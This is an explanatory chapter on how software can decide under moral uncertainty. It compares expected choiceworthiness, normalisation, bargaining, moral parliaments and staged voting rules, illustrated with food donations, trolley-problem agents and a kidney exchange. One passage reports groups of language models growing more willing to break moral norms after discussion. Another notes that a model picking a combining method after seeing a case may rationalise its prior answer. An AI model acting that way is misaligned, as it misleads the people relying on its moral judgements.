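In the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill acknowledges that many philosophers reject the whole project because they think that what a person ought to do depends on which theory is true, not on how confident the person is in each. That position offers little help to a designer who doesn't know which theory is true and whose software must decide where to send the food.

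### When theories give amounts

Maximising expected choiceworthiness treats moral uncertainty the way an insurer treats uncertain facts. It picks the option with the highest value of

*E*(*x*) = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ(*x*)

where *v*ᵢ(*x*) is the value of *x* according to theory *i*. This gives 0.75 for *b*, 0.60 for *a* and 0.24 for *c*. The method takes stakes into account, so even a modest credence that animals matter can be a good reason for Kira to avoid pork.

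The difficulty is that the theories need a common unit. Multiplying all of Theory 4's values by 4 makes *a* win, and multiplying them by 10 makes *c* win. Neither change affects Theory 4's ranking or the relative sizes of its gaps, so the choice of unit alone can make any of the three pantries the winner.

A theory that assigns enormous values can control the decision even when the decision-maker has little credence in it, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left room. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which rates the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has 1% credence in a duty to save anyone in visible danger, which rates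 them −10,000 and −1,000. Weighting these values by credence gives −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room even though it has 99% credence in a theory that rates the left room higher.

Variance normalisation removes the units. It replaces each theory's values with

*N*ᵢ(*x*) = (*v*ᵢ(*x*) − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ, where *σ*ᵢ² = (1/*m*) Σₓ (*v*ᵢ(*x*) − *μ*ᵢ)²

Here *μ*ᵢ is the theory's average value over the *m* options and *σ*ᵢ is its standard deviation. The method then sums the normalised values, weighted by credence. In the example, *b* gets 0.49, *a* 0.17 and *c* −0.66, and these totals don't depend on the units Theory 4 uses. Newberry and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compared ways of giving theories equal say and found this one the most promising.

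However, with only two options, normalisation makes every theory's gap between them the same size, so the method becomes a majority vote weighted by credence. A theory on which the choice is trivial then counts as much as one on which it is a matter of life and death. The designer can reduce this problem by calculating *σ*ᵢ over a wide range of typical decisions, but must then decide which decisions are typical.

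Szabo and colleagues keep the common scale but replace the average. One proposal, a trimmed mean, drops the highest and lowest ratings of each option. If it drops 2/11 of the credence at each end, *b* wins even when Theory 4's values are multiplied by 10. Their other proposal picks the option with the highest median, and they proved that it is never fanatical. In the example, *a* and *b* tie with medians of 0.8, and multiplying Theory 4's values by 10 raises the median of *a* to 1. With the median, Theory 4 therefore can't make *c* win, but the scale still affects the result. When there are only two theories, the median also lets the one with more than half the credence determine every result.

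### Joining theories that rank to theories that measure

Some moral theories assign values to options, while others only rank them. Suppose Theories 1 and 2 assign values on the same scale, while Theories 3 and 4 only rank. MacAskill considered two ways of combining such theories. Both start by merging the theories that share a scale, which here produces a joint theory with a credence of 6/11 and values of 0.93 for *a*, 0.87 for *b* and 0 for *c*.

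- **The multi-step procedure** then reduces the joint theory to its ranking and holds a Borda count among all the rankings. If some theories measure on scales of their own, it first combines them by variance normalisation.
- **The one-step procedure** replaces each bare ranking with Borda scores, divides these scores and the measured values by their standard deviations, and adds everything up, weighted by credence.

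The two procedures choose different pantries:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step (Borda points out of 11) | 14 | 12 | 7 | *a* |
| One-step (normalised total) | 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.55 | *b* |

The multi-step procedure turns the joint theory's tiny preference for *a* over *b* into a full step in the ranking, and more than half the credence supports that step.

It can also make an option lose because the designer has become more confident in a theory that ranks it first. Suppose the weights of the four theories are 4, 1, 4 and 2, so that *b* wins by 13 points to 12. The designer then becomes more confident in Theory 2, which ranks *b* first, and raises its weight from 1 to 3. The joint theory still ranks *a* first, but its weight rises from 5 to 7, and *a* wins by 16 to 15. MacAskill objected to Condorcet rules because of this same failure, and it is a good reason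 to prefer the one-step procedure, as he does.

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, argues that the Borda count turns rankings into amounts of value. It treats Theory 3 as placing *c* halfway between *b* and *a*. A voter's ranking is at least weak evidence of the size of the gaps between options, but a theory that only ranks options has no gaps to estimate. The objection is more serious for the one-step procedure, which weighs these invented amounts against the real amounts from Theories 1 and 2.

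Tarsney also objects that a Borda count depends on how one divides the options. As with the voters, listing a slightly later delivery to *a* as a separate option would make *a* the winner. MacAskill responds by weighting each option by how much of the space of possible actions it covers, much as Procaccia and colleagues weight near-copies of a language model's responses. Tarsney doubts that any natural weighting would keep irrelevant facts from affecting the result.

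He recommends a Condorcet rule called the McKelvey uncovered set. An option *x* covers *y* if

- *x* beats *y* head to head,
- *x* beats everything that *y* beats, and
- everything that beats *x* also beats *y*.

The rule keeps every option that no other option covers. In the example, *a* covers both *b* and *c*, so *a* gets the food. If credence-weighted majorities form a cycle among the three, all three options remain and the designer needs a tie-breaker. Tarsney claims his rule mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to Condorcet rules.

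For food donations, a designer can usually avoid the problem of dividing up options by merging duplicate deliveries. The invented amounts are harder to avoid, so the choice between MacAskill and Tarsney depends mainly on whether the theories that only rank options really contain no information about how much better one option is than another.

### Bargaining between theories

Another approach imagines that each theory has a representative who bargains with the others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the solution that John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. With credences as bargaining power, it picks the outcome that maximises

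Πᵢ (*v*ᵢ(*x*) − *d*ᵢ)^*c*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the value according to theory *i* if the talks fail. Changing a theory's units multiplies the product for every outcome by the same factor, so it cannot change the winner.

Suppose the charity can split the food, and that the food spoils if the talks fail, an outcome every theory rates at 0. The best split then gives about 58% to *b*, 42% to *a* and nothing to *c*. If each theory instead controls its own share of the food when the talks fail, the result is 4/11 for *a*, 5/11 for *b* and 2/11 for *c*, because any other split is worse according to at least one theory. To use the method, we therefore have to decide what happens when the theories fail to agree, instead of how to compare them.

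Dividing resources by credence can also be a method on its own. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which the theories' representatives start with such shares and then trade. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor who would give 60% of her donations to global health and 40% to protecting the future, in line with her credences. Dividing by credence works well for money but poorly for an indivisible decision, such as which room a robot enters.

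The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. The version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* calls it an open question which is better if expected choiceworthiness uses a suitable method of comparing theories.

### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested a less formal version, the moral parliament, in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. Newberry and Ord recommend that the delegates expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority, because each minority vote raises the chance of an outcome the majority dislikes.

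A lottery might still select an option that almost every delegate rejects. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but that the option with the most votes wins. Real delegates would soon notice the deception, but these are imaginary, so the designer can stipulate that they don't.

For example, suppose there is a fourth pantry, *d*, with values of 0.75, 0.76, 0.6 and 0.6 according to the four theories. If the eleven delegates all vote for their favourites, the expected values of the lottery are 0.73, 0.75, 0.49 and 0.36. All the delegates do better by agreeing on *d*, which then wins outright. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would still pick *b*, which averages 0.75 against 0.68 for *d*. Newberry and Ord consider this willingness to compromise a major advantage of the parliament. Someone who trusts the common scale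 could reply that *b* is the better bet, since credence measures how likely a theory is to be right and outvoting a theory does it no harm. The case for compromise is stronger when credences stand for the share of people who hold each view.

If the delegates make no deal in the original case, the plurality winner, *b*, gets the food. The outcome therefore depends on how well they negotiate, and nobody has specified a complete procedure for the negotiation. Newberry and Ord concede that designing an ideal parliament may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

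They also concede that deciding one case at a time can produce a series of choices that is a mistake according to every theory. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson raises the same problem for My Favourite Theory, which he once defended, and for My Favourite Option, the Borda count and variance normalisation. Suppose we have equal credence in three theories and must accept or reject each of three proposals. The table shows the value, under each theory, of accepting each proposal instead of rejecting it.

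| | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | +1 | +1 | −10 |
| Proposal 2 | +1 | −10 | +1 |
| Proposal 3 | −10 | +1 | +1 |
| All three | −8 | −8 | −8 |

My Favourite Option and the Borda count accept every proposal by two to one, and so does variance normalisation if it is applied to each decision separately. Yet according to all three theories, accepting all the proposals is much worse than accepting none. If the theories' numbers are comparable, maximising expected choiceworthiness rejects each proposal. A parliament that considered the proposals together could also reject them all by trading votes, but the more decisions it considers at once, the harder it is to predict what the delegates would agree on.

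### Trolleys in a grid world

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) made an early attempt to turn these ideas into working software. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Their simulated agent moved around a small grid in versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts or stops it. The utilitarian score counted all harm, while the score for deontology, a duty-based theory, counted only harm the agent caused.

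Under Nash voting, each theory has a learning program that casts votes for or against actions. Both programs have the same budget for each episode, and the software weights their votes by credence. Under variance voting, the programs have no such freedom. The software calculates each theory's values for the available actions and picks the action with the highest

Σᵢ *c*ᵢ (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *x*) − *μ*ᵢ(*s*)) / *σ*ᵢ

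Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *x*) is the total value, according to theory *i*, that the agent can expect if it takes action *x* in situation *s* and then follows the joint policy. The software averages the variance *σ*ᵢ² over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence in cases where more is at stake.

Nash voting did badly when there was only one decision. Each program learned to spend its whole voting budget on its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won whether the trolley threatened two people or many. When each episode contained two trolley problems, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people at risk began to affect the outcome.

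Nash voting also failed to compromise. In one environment the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. With ten people in the trolley's path, the values are:

| | Push the man | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option under both theories, but Nash voting almost never chose it. Nash voting did choose it occasionally when each program trained without knowing its opponent's theory, because the programs could no longer plan their votes around their opponents. This supports Newberry and Ord's idea of keeping delegates ignorant, and suggests that designers could do this in practice by training delegates under different rules from those they will face.

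If variance voting normalises over this one choice, it selects the compromise, diverting the trolley, whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%.

The weakness of variance voting appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever favour, with values of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. In many cases the agent then stopped diverting the trolley from a crowd towards one person and did nothing, whereas Nash voting was unaffected. The new action greatly increases the variance of the utilitarian values, so normalisation shrinks the utilitarian gap between the other two options. If ten people are at risk and the values are normalised over this choice alone, utilitarianism needs more than 50% of the credence to win without the doomsday action and more than 77% with it.

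Ecoffet and Lehman did not say which voting method was best. Their experiments used two theories with payoffs they had chosen themselves, and training under Nash voting was often unstable. The experiments are good evidence that each method can fail in a particular way, but not of how often it would.

### Later tests and language models

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) applied the one-step procedure to language models. They trained three small models on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and gave the models equal weight. The combination matched common-sense moral judgements 82.3% of the time, compared with 77.1%, 76.5% and 71.5% for the separate models.

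Three doctoral students in philosophy then judged 16 pairs of actions. They agreed with the combination on 14 and with Delphi, a model trained directly on popular moral judgements, on 13. The sample is tiny, and the cases were easy because the tests contained no moral dilemmas. With two options and equal weights, the procedure was just a majority vote among the three models. The ratings in the "utilitarian" examples covered only the well-being of the person described, not that of everyone affected. The students complained mainly that neither system gave reasons.

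*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) instead lets the designer rank some theories strictly above others. For example, an absolute ban on stealing, if given priority, works like a hard constraint, so an agent will not steal insulin however much good the theft would do. The designer still needs another method to settle conflicts between theories of equal priority.

Credences might also depend on the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a robot with little time to calculate should give less weight to utilitarianism when an action's consequences are hard to predict. They allow a different set of credences for each action and show that the robot can then reject an option that ranks highest under every theory. Suppose *x* scores 10 and *y* scores 9 under utilitarianism, while under deontology they score 2 and 1. With equal credences, *x* wins 6 to 5.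 If the credence in utilitarianism falls to 1/11 for *x* only, *x*'s score drops to 2.7 and *y* wins.

Szabo and Modgil defend this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. The defence is not very convincing. Doubt about consequences is doubt about facts, and utilitarianism already allows for it by using expected values. Lowering the credence as well penalises an action because its consequences are hard to predict, even when both theories still favour it.

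Language models could also act as delegates in a moral parliament. *MoralReason* (2025) describes training them to apply utilitarian, duty-based or virtue-based reasoning to unfamiliar cases, using 680 ambiguous scenarios. But discussion may also change the models' judgments. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that, for all six models tested, groups of identical models were more willing to break moral norms for the greater good after six rounds of discussion than the same model was alone. Those models were not assigned theories to represent, so delegates might behave differently. A designer could check by comparing the parliament's results with and without discussion.

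In *MET* (2026), a language model chooses from five methods listed in its prompt, including committing to a single theory, maximising expected value and avoiding the most harmful outcome. This is risky because the choice of method can determine the answer. If the model chooses after seeing the case, it may pick the method that supports the answer it was already likely to give.

### Six methods and nine charities

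*Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024) provides the clearest comparison of methods on a single problem. The research organisation's tool lets donors choose worldviews, assign a credence to each, and see how different methods would divide a budget between charitable projects.

Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to model the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Two thirds of the model's delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates considered nine hypothetical projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophe prevention.

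| Method | What it funded |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Prevention of catastrophes |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A broad mix, with little for global health |
| Moral marketplace (each worldview spends its own share) | One of the two widest mixes |
| Nash bargaining | Almost the same mix as the moral marketplace |

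Some of these differences follow directly from how the methods work. For example, a moral marketplace usually funds several projects because it divides the money before anyone chooses. More interestingly, ranked-choice voting and expected choiceworthiness disagreed about catastrophes because a few worldviews assign them enormous stakes.

The results depended on factual assumptions as well as on the voting method. In a separate test with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, Rethink Priorities multiplied the assumed benefit of one project, a campaign to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, by ten. Expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining then favoured the project, but approval voting still did not. The researchers had to choose all the values themselves and found it hard to agree on them. They also warn that their scoring system may misrepresent theories based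 on duties.

Rethink Priorities concludes that uncertainty about moral theories leads to uncertainty about methods for combining them, much as a vote on voting rules requires a voting rule. A designer can still look for cases where the methods agree. In a later version of the tool for animal charities, Rethink Priorities found that a Borda count and ranked-choice voting both picked shrimp.

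## Combining rules in stages

A designer who sees merit in both the Borda count and the Condorcet test can combine them by applying one rule first and keeping the other for cases the first leaves open. In 1958, for example, the economist Duncan Black proposed picking the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise using the Borda count. The mathematician Edward Nanson had combined the two differently in 1882. His rule eliminates every alternative with a below-average Borda score, runs a new Borda count on the rest, and repeats this until no more drop out.

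Both rules pick *a* on the eleven votes. Black's rule stops at its first stage, because *a* beats *b* and *c* by 6 to 5 each. Under Nanson's rule, the Borda scores are 12 for *a*, 14 for *b* and 7 for *c*. The average is 11, so *c* drops out. In the second count *a* has 6 points and *b* has 5, so *b* drops out too.

Nanson's rule never eliminates a Condorcet winner. With *n* voters and *m* alternatives, the average Borda score is *n*(*m* − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than *n*/2 votes in each of its *m* − 1 pairwise contests, so its score is always above the average. Fioravanti and colleagues list both rules among those that agree whenever majority preferences contain no cycles, so the choice between them matters only when there is a cycle.

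Black's rule and Nanson's rule pick different winners in the earlier cycle, in which one of the two *b*, *a*, *c* voters swaps *a* and *c*. The Borda scores are then 11 for *a*, 14 for *b* and 8 for *c*. Black's rule falls back on Borda and picks *b*. Under Nanson's rule, *a* is exactly on the average and stays in, *c* drops out, and *a* beats *b* by 6 to 5. Some versions of Nanson's rule also eliminate alternatives that are exactly on the average, in which case *b* would win. Using "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" in the code would therefore change where the food goes.

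Black's rule has the advantage of being monotonic, since moving a winner up some ballots can only improve its head-to-head results and its Borda score. Under Nanson's rule, the same change can sometimes make the winner lose, because it can alter the order of elimination and leave the winner facing a stronger rival.

### Shortlisting the winners of several rules

Black and Nanson each designed a particular combination. Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2012), in *Combining Voting Rules Together*, proposed a method that works with any set of rules:

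1. Apply every rule to the votes and put the winners on a shortlist.
2. If the shortlist contains one alternative, that alternative wins.
3. Otherwise, apply the same rules again to the shortlist alone.
4. If the shortlist stops shrinking, use a tie-break.

They write the combination of rules X and Y as X + Y. Here are some combinations applied to the eleven votes:

| Combination | Shortlist | Winner |
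|---|---|---|
| Plurality + Copeland | *a* and *b* | *a*, by 6 to 5 |
| Plurality + veto | *b* | *b* |
| Plurality + veto + Borda + Kemeny | *a* and *b* | *a*, by 6 to 5 |

Plurality and veto select the same alternative, so there is no run-off to reveal that a majority prefers *a*. Adding more scoring rules would not help, because they all select *b* here. In the last combination, three rules select *b* and only Kemeny selects *a*, but *a* still wins because the method does not count how many rules select each alternative. Including the same rule twice therefore makes no difference. A designer who wants the rules to act as checks on one another should choose them from different families.

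When the designer combines two ordinary rules, each with a single winner, the shortlist never has more than two alternatives. The next round is a majority vote, and only an exact tie requires a tie-break. With three or more rules, the method can get stuck. Take these nineteen votes:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | *a*, *c*, *b* |
| 4 | *b*, *a*, *c* |
| 3 | *b*, *c*, *a* |
| 4 | *c*, *a*, *b* |
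| 2 | *c*, *b*, *a* |

Plurality picks *b*, which has seven first places to six for each of the others. Borda picks *c*, by 21 points to 20 for *a* and 16 for *b*. Copeland picks *a*, which beats both rivals by 10 to 9. All three alternatives are on the shortlist, so a second round changes nothing and the tie-break determines the winner. If ties go to *c*, the Condorcet winner, *a*, loses even though the designer included Copeland, a Condorcet rule.

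Combining the rules two at a time avoids this. Plurality + Borda produces a run-off between *b* and *c*, which *c* wins by 12 to 7. Combining the result with Copeland produces a run-off between *c* and *a*, which *a* wins. However, if the three rules pick three alternatives that form a cycle, the order in which the designer pairs the rules determines the winner.

### Which properties survive the combination

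Narodytska and colleagues proved that a combined rule has some properties if just one of its component rules has them, provided that the tie-break has them too. For other properties, every component rule must have them, and two properties can be lost even when every component rule has them.

| Property | When the combination has it |
|---|---|
| Picks an alternative that everyone ranks first | One member and the tie-break have it |
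| Picks an alternative that a majority ranks first | One member and the tie-break have it |
| Picks the Condorcet winner | One member and the tie-break have it |
| Never picks a Condorcet loser, which loses to every other alternative head to head | One member and the tie-break have it |
| Never picks an alternative when everyone prefers another | Every member has it |
| Treats all voters alike | Every member and the tie-break have it |
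| Monotonicity | May fail even if every member has it |
| Consistency across electorates | Fails for any two different scoring rules |

The Condorcet winner is safe because one rule shortlists it in every round, and a suitable tie-break picks it if the process gets stuck. A similar mechanism protects against Condorcet losers. Suppose three voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank *b*, *c*, *a* and two rank *c*, *b*, *a*. Plurality picks *a*, although *a* loses to both rivals by 4 to 3. Borda never picks a Condorcet loser, and here it picks *b*. In plurality + Borda, *a* and *b* meet in a run-off, which *b* wins.

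One good member is not enough to rule out an alternative when everyone prefers another. Suppose the votes are as follows:

- Three voters rank *z*, *x*, *y*, *w*.
- Two rank *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*.
- Two rank *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*.

Plurality picks *z*. Under veto, *x* and *y* tie with no last places, and we assume the tie goes to *y*. In the run-off, *y* beats *z* by 4 to 3, although all seven voters prefer *x* to *y*. Plurality alone never produces this kind of result, but combining it with veto does not rule it out, because *x* is not on the shortlist.

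Narodytska and colleagues use a profile of sixteen votes to show how monotonicity fails. Six voters rank *b*, *c*, *a*, four rank *c*, *a*, *b*, three rank *a*, *b*, *c* and three rank *a*, *c*, *b*. Ties go to *c* first, then *a*, then *b*. Under plurality, *a* and *b* tie with six first places and *a* goes through. Borda picks *c* with 17 points, and *c* wins the run-off by 10 to 6. If one of the *a*, *c*, *b* voters moves *c* to first place, plurality picks *b* instead of *a*. The extra support therefore gives *c* a stronger opponent, and *c* loses the run-off by 9 to 7.

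Consistency fails when two panels that each choose *a* choose *b* after merging. In the first panel, three members rank *a*, *b*, *c* and two rank *b*, *c*, *a*. Plurality picks *a*, Borda picks *b* by 7 points to 6, and *a* wins the run-off by 3 to 2. The second panel is the six-member one from earlier whose votes form a perfect cycle: two *a*, *c*, *b*, two *c*, *b*, *a* and two *b*, *a*, *c*. Every alternative ties under both rules, and *a* wins if ties go to *a*. When the panels merge, plurality still picks *a* and Borda still picks *b*, but *b* now wins the run-off by 6 to 5.

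These losses matter most to a charity that merges regional votes or has to explain its decisions to pantries. Another drawback is that the Condorcet test makes the whole combination a Condorcet rule, which by Moulin's theorem can violate participation.

### Making useful lies harder to find

A voter who lies under a combination has to get an alternative onto the shortlist and then through the run-off. Narodytska and colleagues hoped this would make a successful lie harder to work out. Others had already tried running rules one after another for this purpose. In 2003, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm added a preliminary round of head-to-head contests that eliminates half the alternatives. They showed that finding a useful lie under plurality or Borda then becomes NP-hard, which is the sense of "hard" used in the earlier table of properties.

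No general law says that a combination is harder to manipulate than its members. Narodytska and colleagues constructed artificial rules that are each hard to manipulate but easy in combination, and others for which the reverse holds. Their results for familiar rules are also mixed:

- A single voter can quickly find a useful lie, if there is one, under any combination of two scoring rules.
- Combining instant run-off with plurality, veto or Borda keeps the problem NP-hard even for one voter.
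- If voters have unequal weights and there are three alternatives, groups can easily manipulate plurality, minimax and Copeland, but the problem is NP-hard for any two of them combined.

Unequal weights matter in practice, since the Pittsburgh participants gave each staff member far more votes than each donor. The difficulty comes from dividing the group's weight precisely. In the proof for plurality + Copeland, a group that wants *c* to win must use half of its weight to put *a* first, which keeps *b* off the shortlist, and the other half to rank *c* above *a*, so that *c* wins the run-off. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two sets with equal totals is a well-known NP-hard problem.

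It is easy for a small panel, though. There are only about four million ways to divide 23 people into two groups, and a computer can check them all in seconds. NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst case, so it offers little protection when there are few voters or most cases are easier.

Narodytska and colleagues' experiments confirm this weakness. They generated random elections under plurality + Borda and measured how many liars different quick methods needed to change the result. A method designed for Borda alone needed more liars than necessary, but one adapted to the combination did very well. In elections with four alternatives, where the researchers could calculate the true minimum, the adapted method averaged no more than about a quarter of a liar above it. With 32 voters and uniformly random votes, for example, it needed an average of 3.07 liars, compared with a minimum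 of 2.85.

Eliminating alternatives by Borda score gives somewhat more protection against manipulation, but the protection is still poor. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011) reports tests on Nanson's rule and on Baldwin's, which removes only the alternative with the lowest Borda score in each round. A quick method that almost always finds the best lie under Borda found it in 76% to 80% of five-candidate elections under these two rules.

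With the eleven votes, voters can find a successful lie without a computer. One of the two *b*, *a*, *c* voters can elect *b* under Black's rule by ranking *a* last, because this creates a cycle and Borda then decides the winner. The same lie works under plurality + Copeland, unless Copeland's three-way tie is broken in favor of *a*. Under Nanson's rule, both *b*, *a*, *c* voters have to lie. As under single rules, these lies require knowledge of the other votes. In a virtual democracy, the lack of that knowledge is better protection than computational difficulty, so resistance to lying is not a strong reason to combine rules.

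### Approval voting with a run-off

Laslier's voting theorists liked approval voting best, but on the eleven votes its result depended on how many alternatives each person approved. Adding a run-off reduces this problem. Voters approve as many alternatives as they like, the system selects two finalists, and a majority vote decides between them. If everyone approves only a favourite, *a* and *b* are the finalists and *a* wins by 6 to 5. If the *b*, *a*, *c* and *c*, *a*, *b* voters approve their top two, *a* and *b* are still the finalists and *a* still wins.

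This protection is incomplete. If the three voters who rank *b* first, *c* second and *a* third approve their top two, and everyone else approves only their first choice, *b* and *c* get five approvals each and *a* gets four. The final is between *b* and *c*, and *b* wins 9 to 2.

Delemazure, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Approval with Runoff*, point out that there are many ways to choose the finalists. Several of them pick the pair *x*, *y* with the highest value of

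*S*(*x*) + *S*(*y*) − *α* · *S*(*xy*)

where *S*(*x*) is the number of voters who approve *x* and *S*(*xy*) is the number who approve both. With *α* = 0, the two most approved alternatives reach the final. With *α* = 1, the finalists are the pair for which the most voters approve at least one of the two. A value of ½ is a compromise.

In one of their examples, two of seventeen voters approve only *p*, six approve *p* and *q*, four approve *p*, *q* and *r*, four approve *r* and *s*, and one approves only *s*.

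| Finalists | *α* = 0 | *α* = ½ | *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* | **22** | 17 | 12 |
| *p* and *r* | 20 | **18** | 16 |
| *p* and *s* | 17 | 17 | **17** |

In Delemazure and colleagues' rankings, *q* beats *p* by 12 to 5, while *p* beats both *r* and *s*. So *q* wins if the finalists are the two most approved alternatives, and *p* wins under the other two methods. A more varied final represents more voters, but here it also excludes *q*, which most voters prefer to the winner.

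Holding a run-off between the two most approved alternatives is monotonic. It also never elects an alternative if everyone ranks another higher and someone approves only the higher-ranked of the two. However, adding a near-copy of an alternative can change the winner. Suppose two voters approve only *a*, one approves only *b*, and ten approve both but prefer *b*. Then *b* wins the run-off by 11 to 2. If the software lists a second delivery time for *a*, the two versions of *a* get twelve approvals each and *b* gets eleven, so *b* misses the run-off.

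With *α* = 1, near-copies do no harm unless some alternative is approved by everyone who approves anything, but the rule is no longer monotonic. Delemazure and colleagues proved that no approval rule with a run-off can treat all alternatives alike, be monotonic and have this limited protection against copies. A designer who can merge duplicates before the vote should therefore send the two most approved alternatives to the run-off.

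Run-offs are attractive in politics partly because voters can watch the finalists debate between rounds and may learn something. Software that calculates both rounds at once loses this benefit. A charity could restore some of it by showing the two finalists to a dispatcher, who might know that one pantry's freezer has broken.

### Filtering before or after the vote

A stage can also be a moral or legal test. Suppose the donation is raw meat and *c* has no working refrigerator, so the law forbids sending the meat there. If the software removes *c* before the vote, *a* beats *b* by 6 to 5. If it runs a Borda count first and then tests the winner, *b* wins with 14 points and passes. The order matters because *b*'s Borda lead comes from its 9-to-2 win over *c*.

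The case for filtering first is that a forbidden option should not affect the choice among the permitted ones. If the votes on *c* count, anyone who can add forbidden options to the list can change the result without breaking any rule. Filtering first also guarantees that the winner is permitted.

Voting first suits someone who wants to use the position of *c* as weak evidence about *a* and *b*. It also saves time when there are hundreds of options and each takes a lawyer an hour to check, because the lawyer usually needs to check only one or two. And it leaves a record of how often the filter rejects the winning option, which may show that a constraint is too strict.

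The filter should normally come first if it is clear and easy to apply, like a check for a refrigerator. The software can also run the vote on the full list, without acting on the result, to keep a record of overruled votes.

If the vote comes first, the designer has to decide what happens when the winner fails the check. Suppose, in a different case with eleven voters, two rank *a*, *b*, *c*, four rank *c*, *a*, *b*, four rank *b*, *c*, *a* and one ranks *c*, *b*, *a*. Borda gives *c* 14 points, *b* 11 and *a* 8. If *c* is illegal, choosing the runner-up elects *b*, but recounting without *c* elects *a* by 6 to 5. Recounting is easier to defend because it gives the same result as filtering first.

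Using a Condorcet rule for the vote avoids much of the problem. A permissible Condorcet winner is still the Condorcet winner after the software removes other options, so with the original eleven votes, Copeland picks *a* in either order. The order can still matter when majorities form a cycle.

Whoever writes the filter may end up making the decision, because the vote can't change the outcome when only one option passes. The designer should count how often this happens in a sample of past cases.

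Sometimes no option passes the filter. Refusing to act is one response, but inaction has consequences and should go through the filter like any other option. A charity can ask a dispatcher to decide, or compost the food, but when a car's brakes fail there is no time to ask anyone and no harmless way to do nothing. The designer therefore needs to rank the constraints in advance and let the software drop them one at a time, starting with the least important, until an option passes. For the donation, this could mean giving up a 30-minute limit on driving but never the requirement for refrigeration. The software can then hold the vote among the options that pass.

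### A kidney exchange that breaks ties by public opinion

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built a system of this kind for the life-and-death decision of which patients receive kidneys. A kidney exchange serves patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. If each of two patients is compatible with the other's donor, the two pairs can swap. Longer cycles are possible, but exchanges usually limit them to a few pairs because surgeons have to perform all the operations at the same time so that no donor backs out.

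Several arrangements can achieve the largest possible number of transplants. For example, one pair may be able to swap with either of two others, but not with both. Exchanges in the United States often settle such choices with weights set by a committee. Freedman and colleagues wanted to base the weights on public judgements instead.

The researchers began by asking 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient characteristics that should affect priority and four that should not. Age had the most support, with 80 people for and 10 against. Health behaviour such as drinking had 53 for and 5 against, and general health had 44 for and 9 against. Support then fell sharply, to 18 for having dependants. They kept the top three.

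Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used for reward models, to the pooled answers.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
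| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Since everyone compared every pair of patients, the weights rank the patients by their Borda scores. The system's tie-breaks therefore follow a Borda count that the researchers held once, in advance, rather than a new vote for each kidney.

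The software solves two problems in turn. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*, treating all patients equally. It then chooses the set of exchanges that maximises

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ over the patients *i* who receive a kidney, subject to at least *Q* transplants

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of patient *i*'s type. A popular patient can therefore never displace two unpopular ones. Freedman and colleagues gave a good reason for this order: they had asked people to choose between one patient and another, never between one patient and two, so the answers could not justify such a trade.

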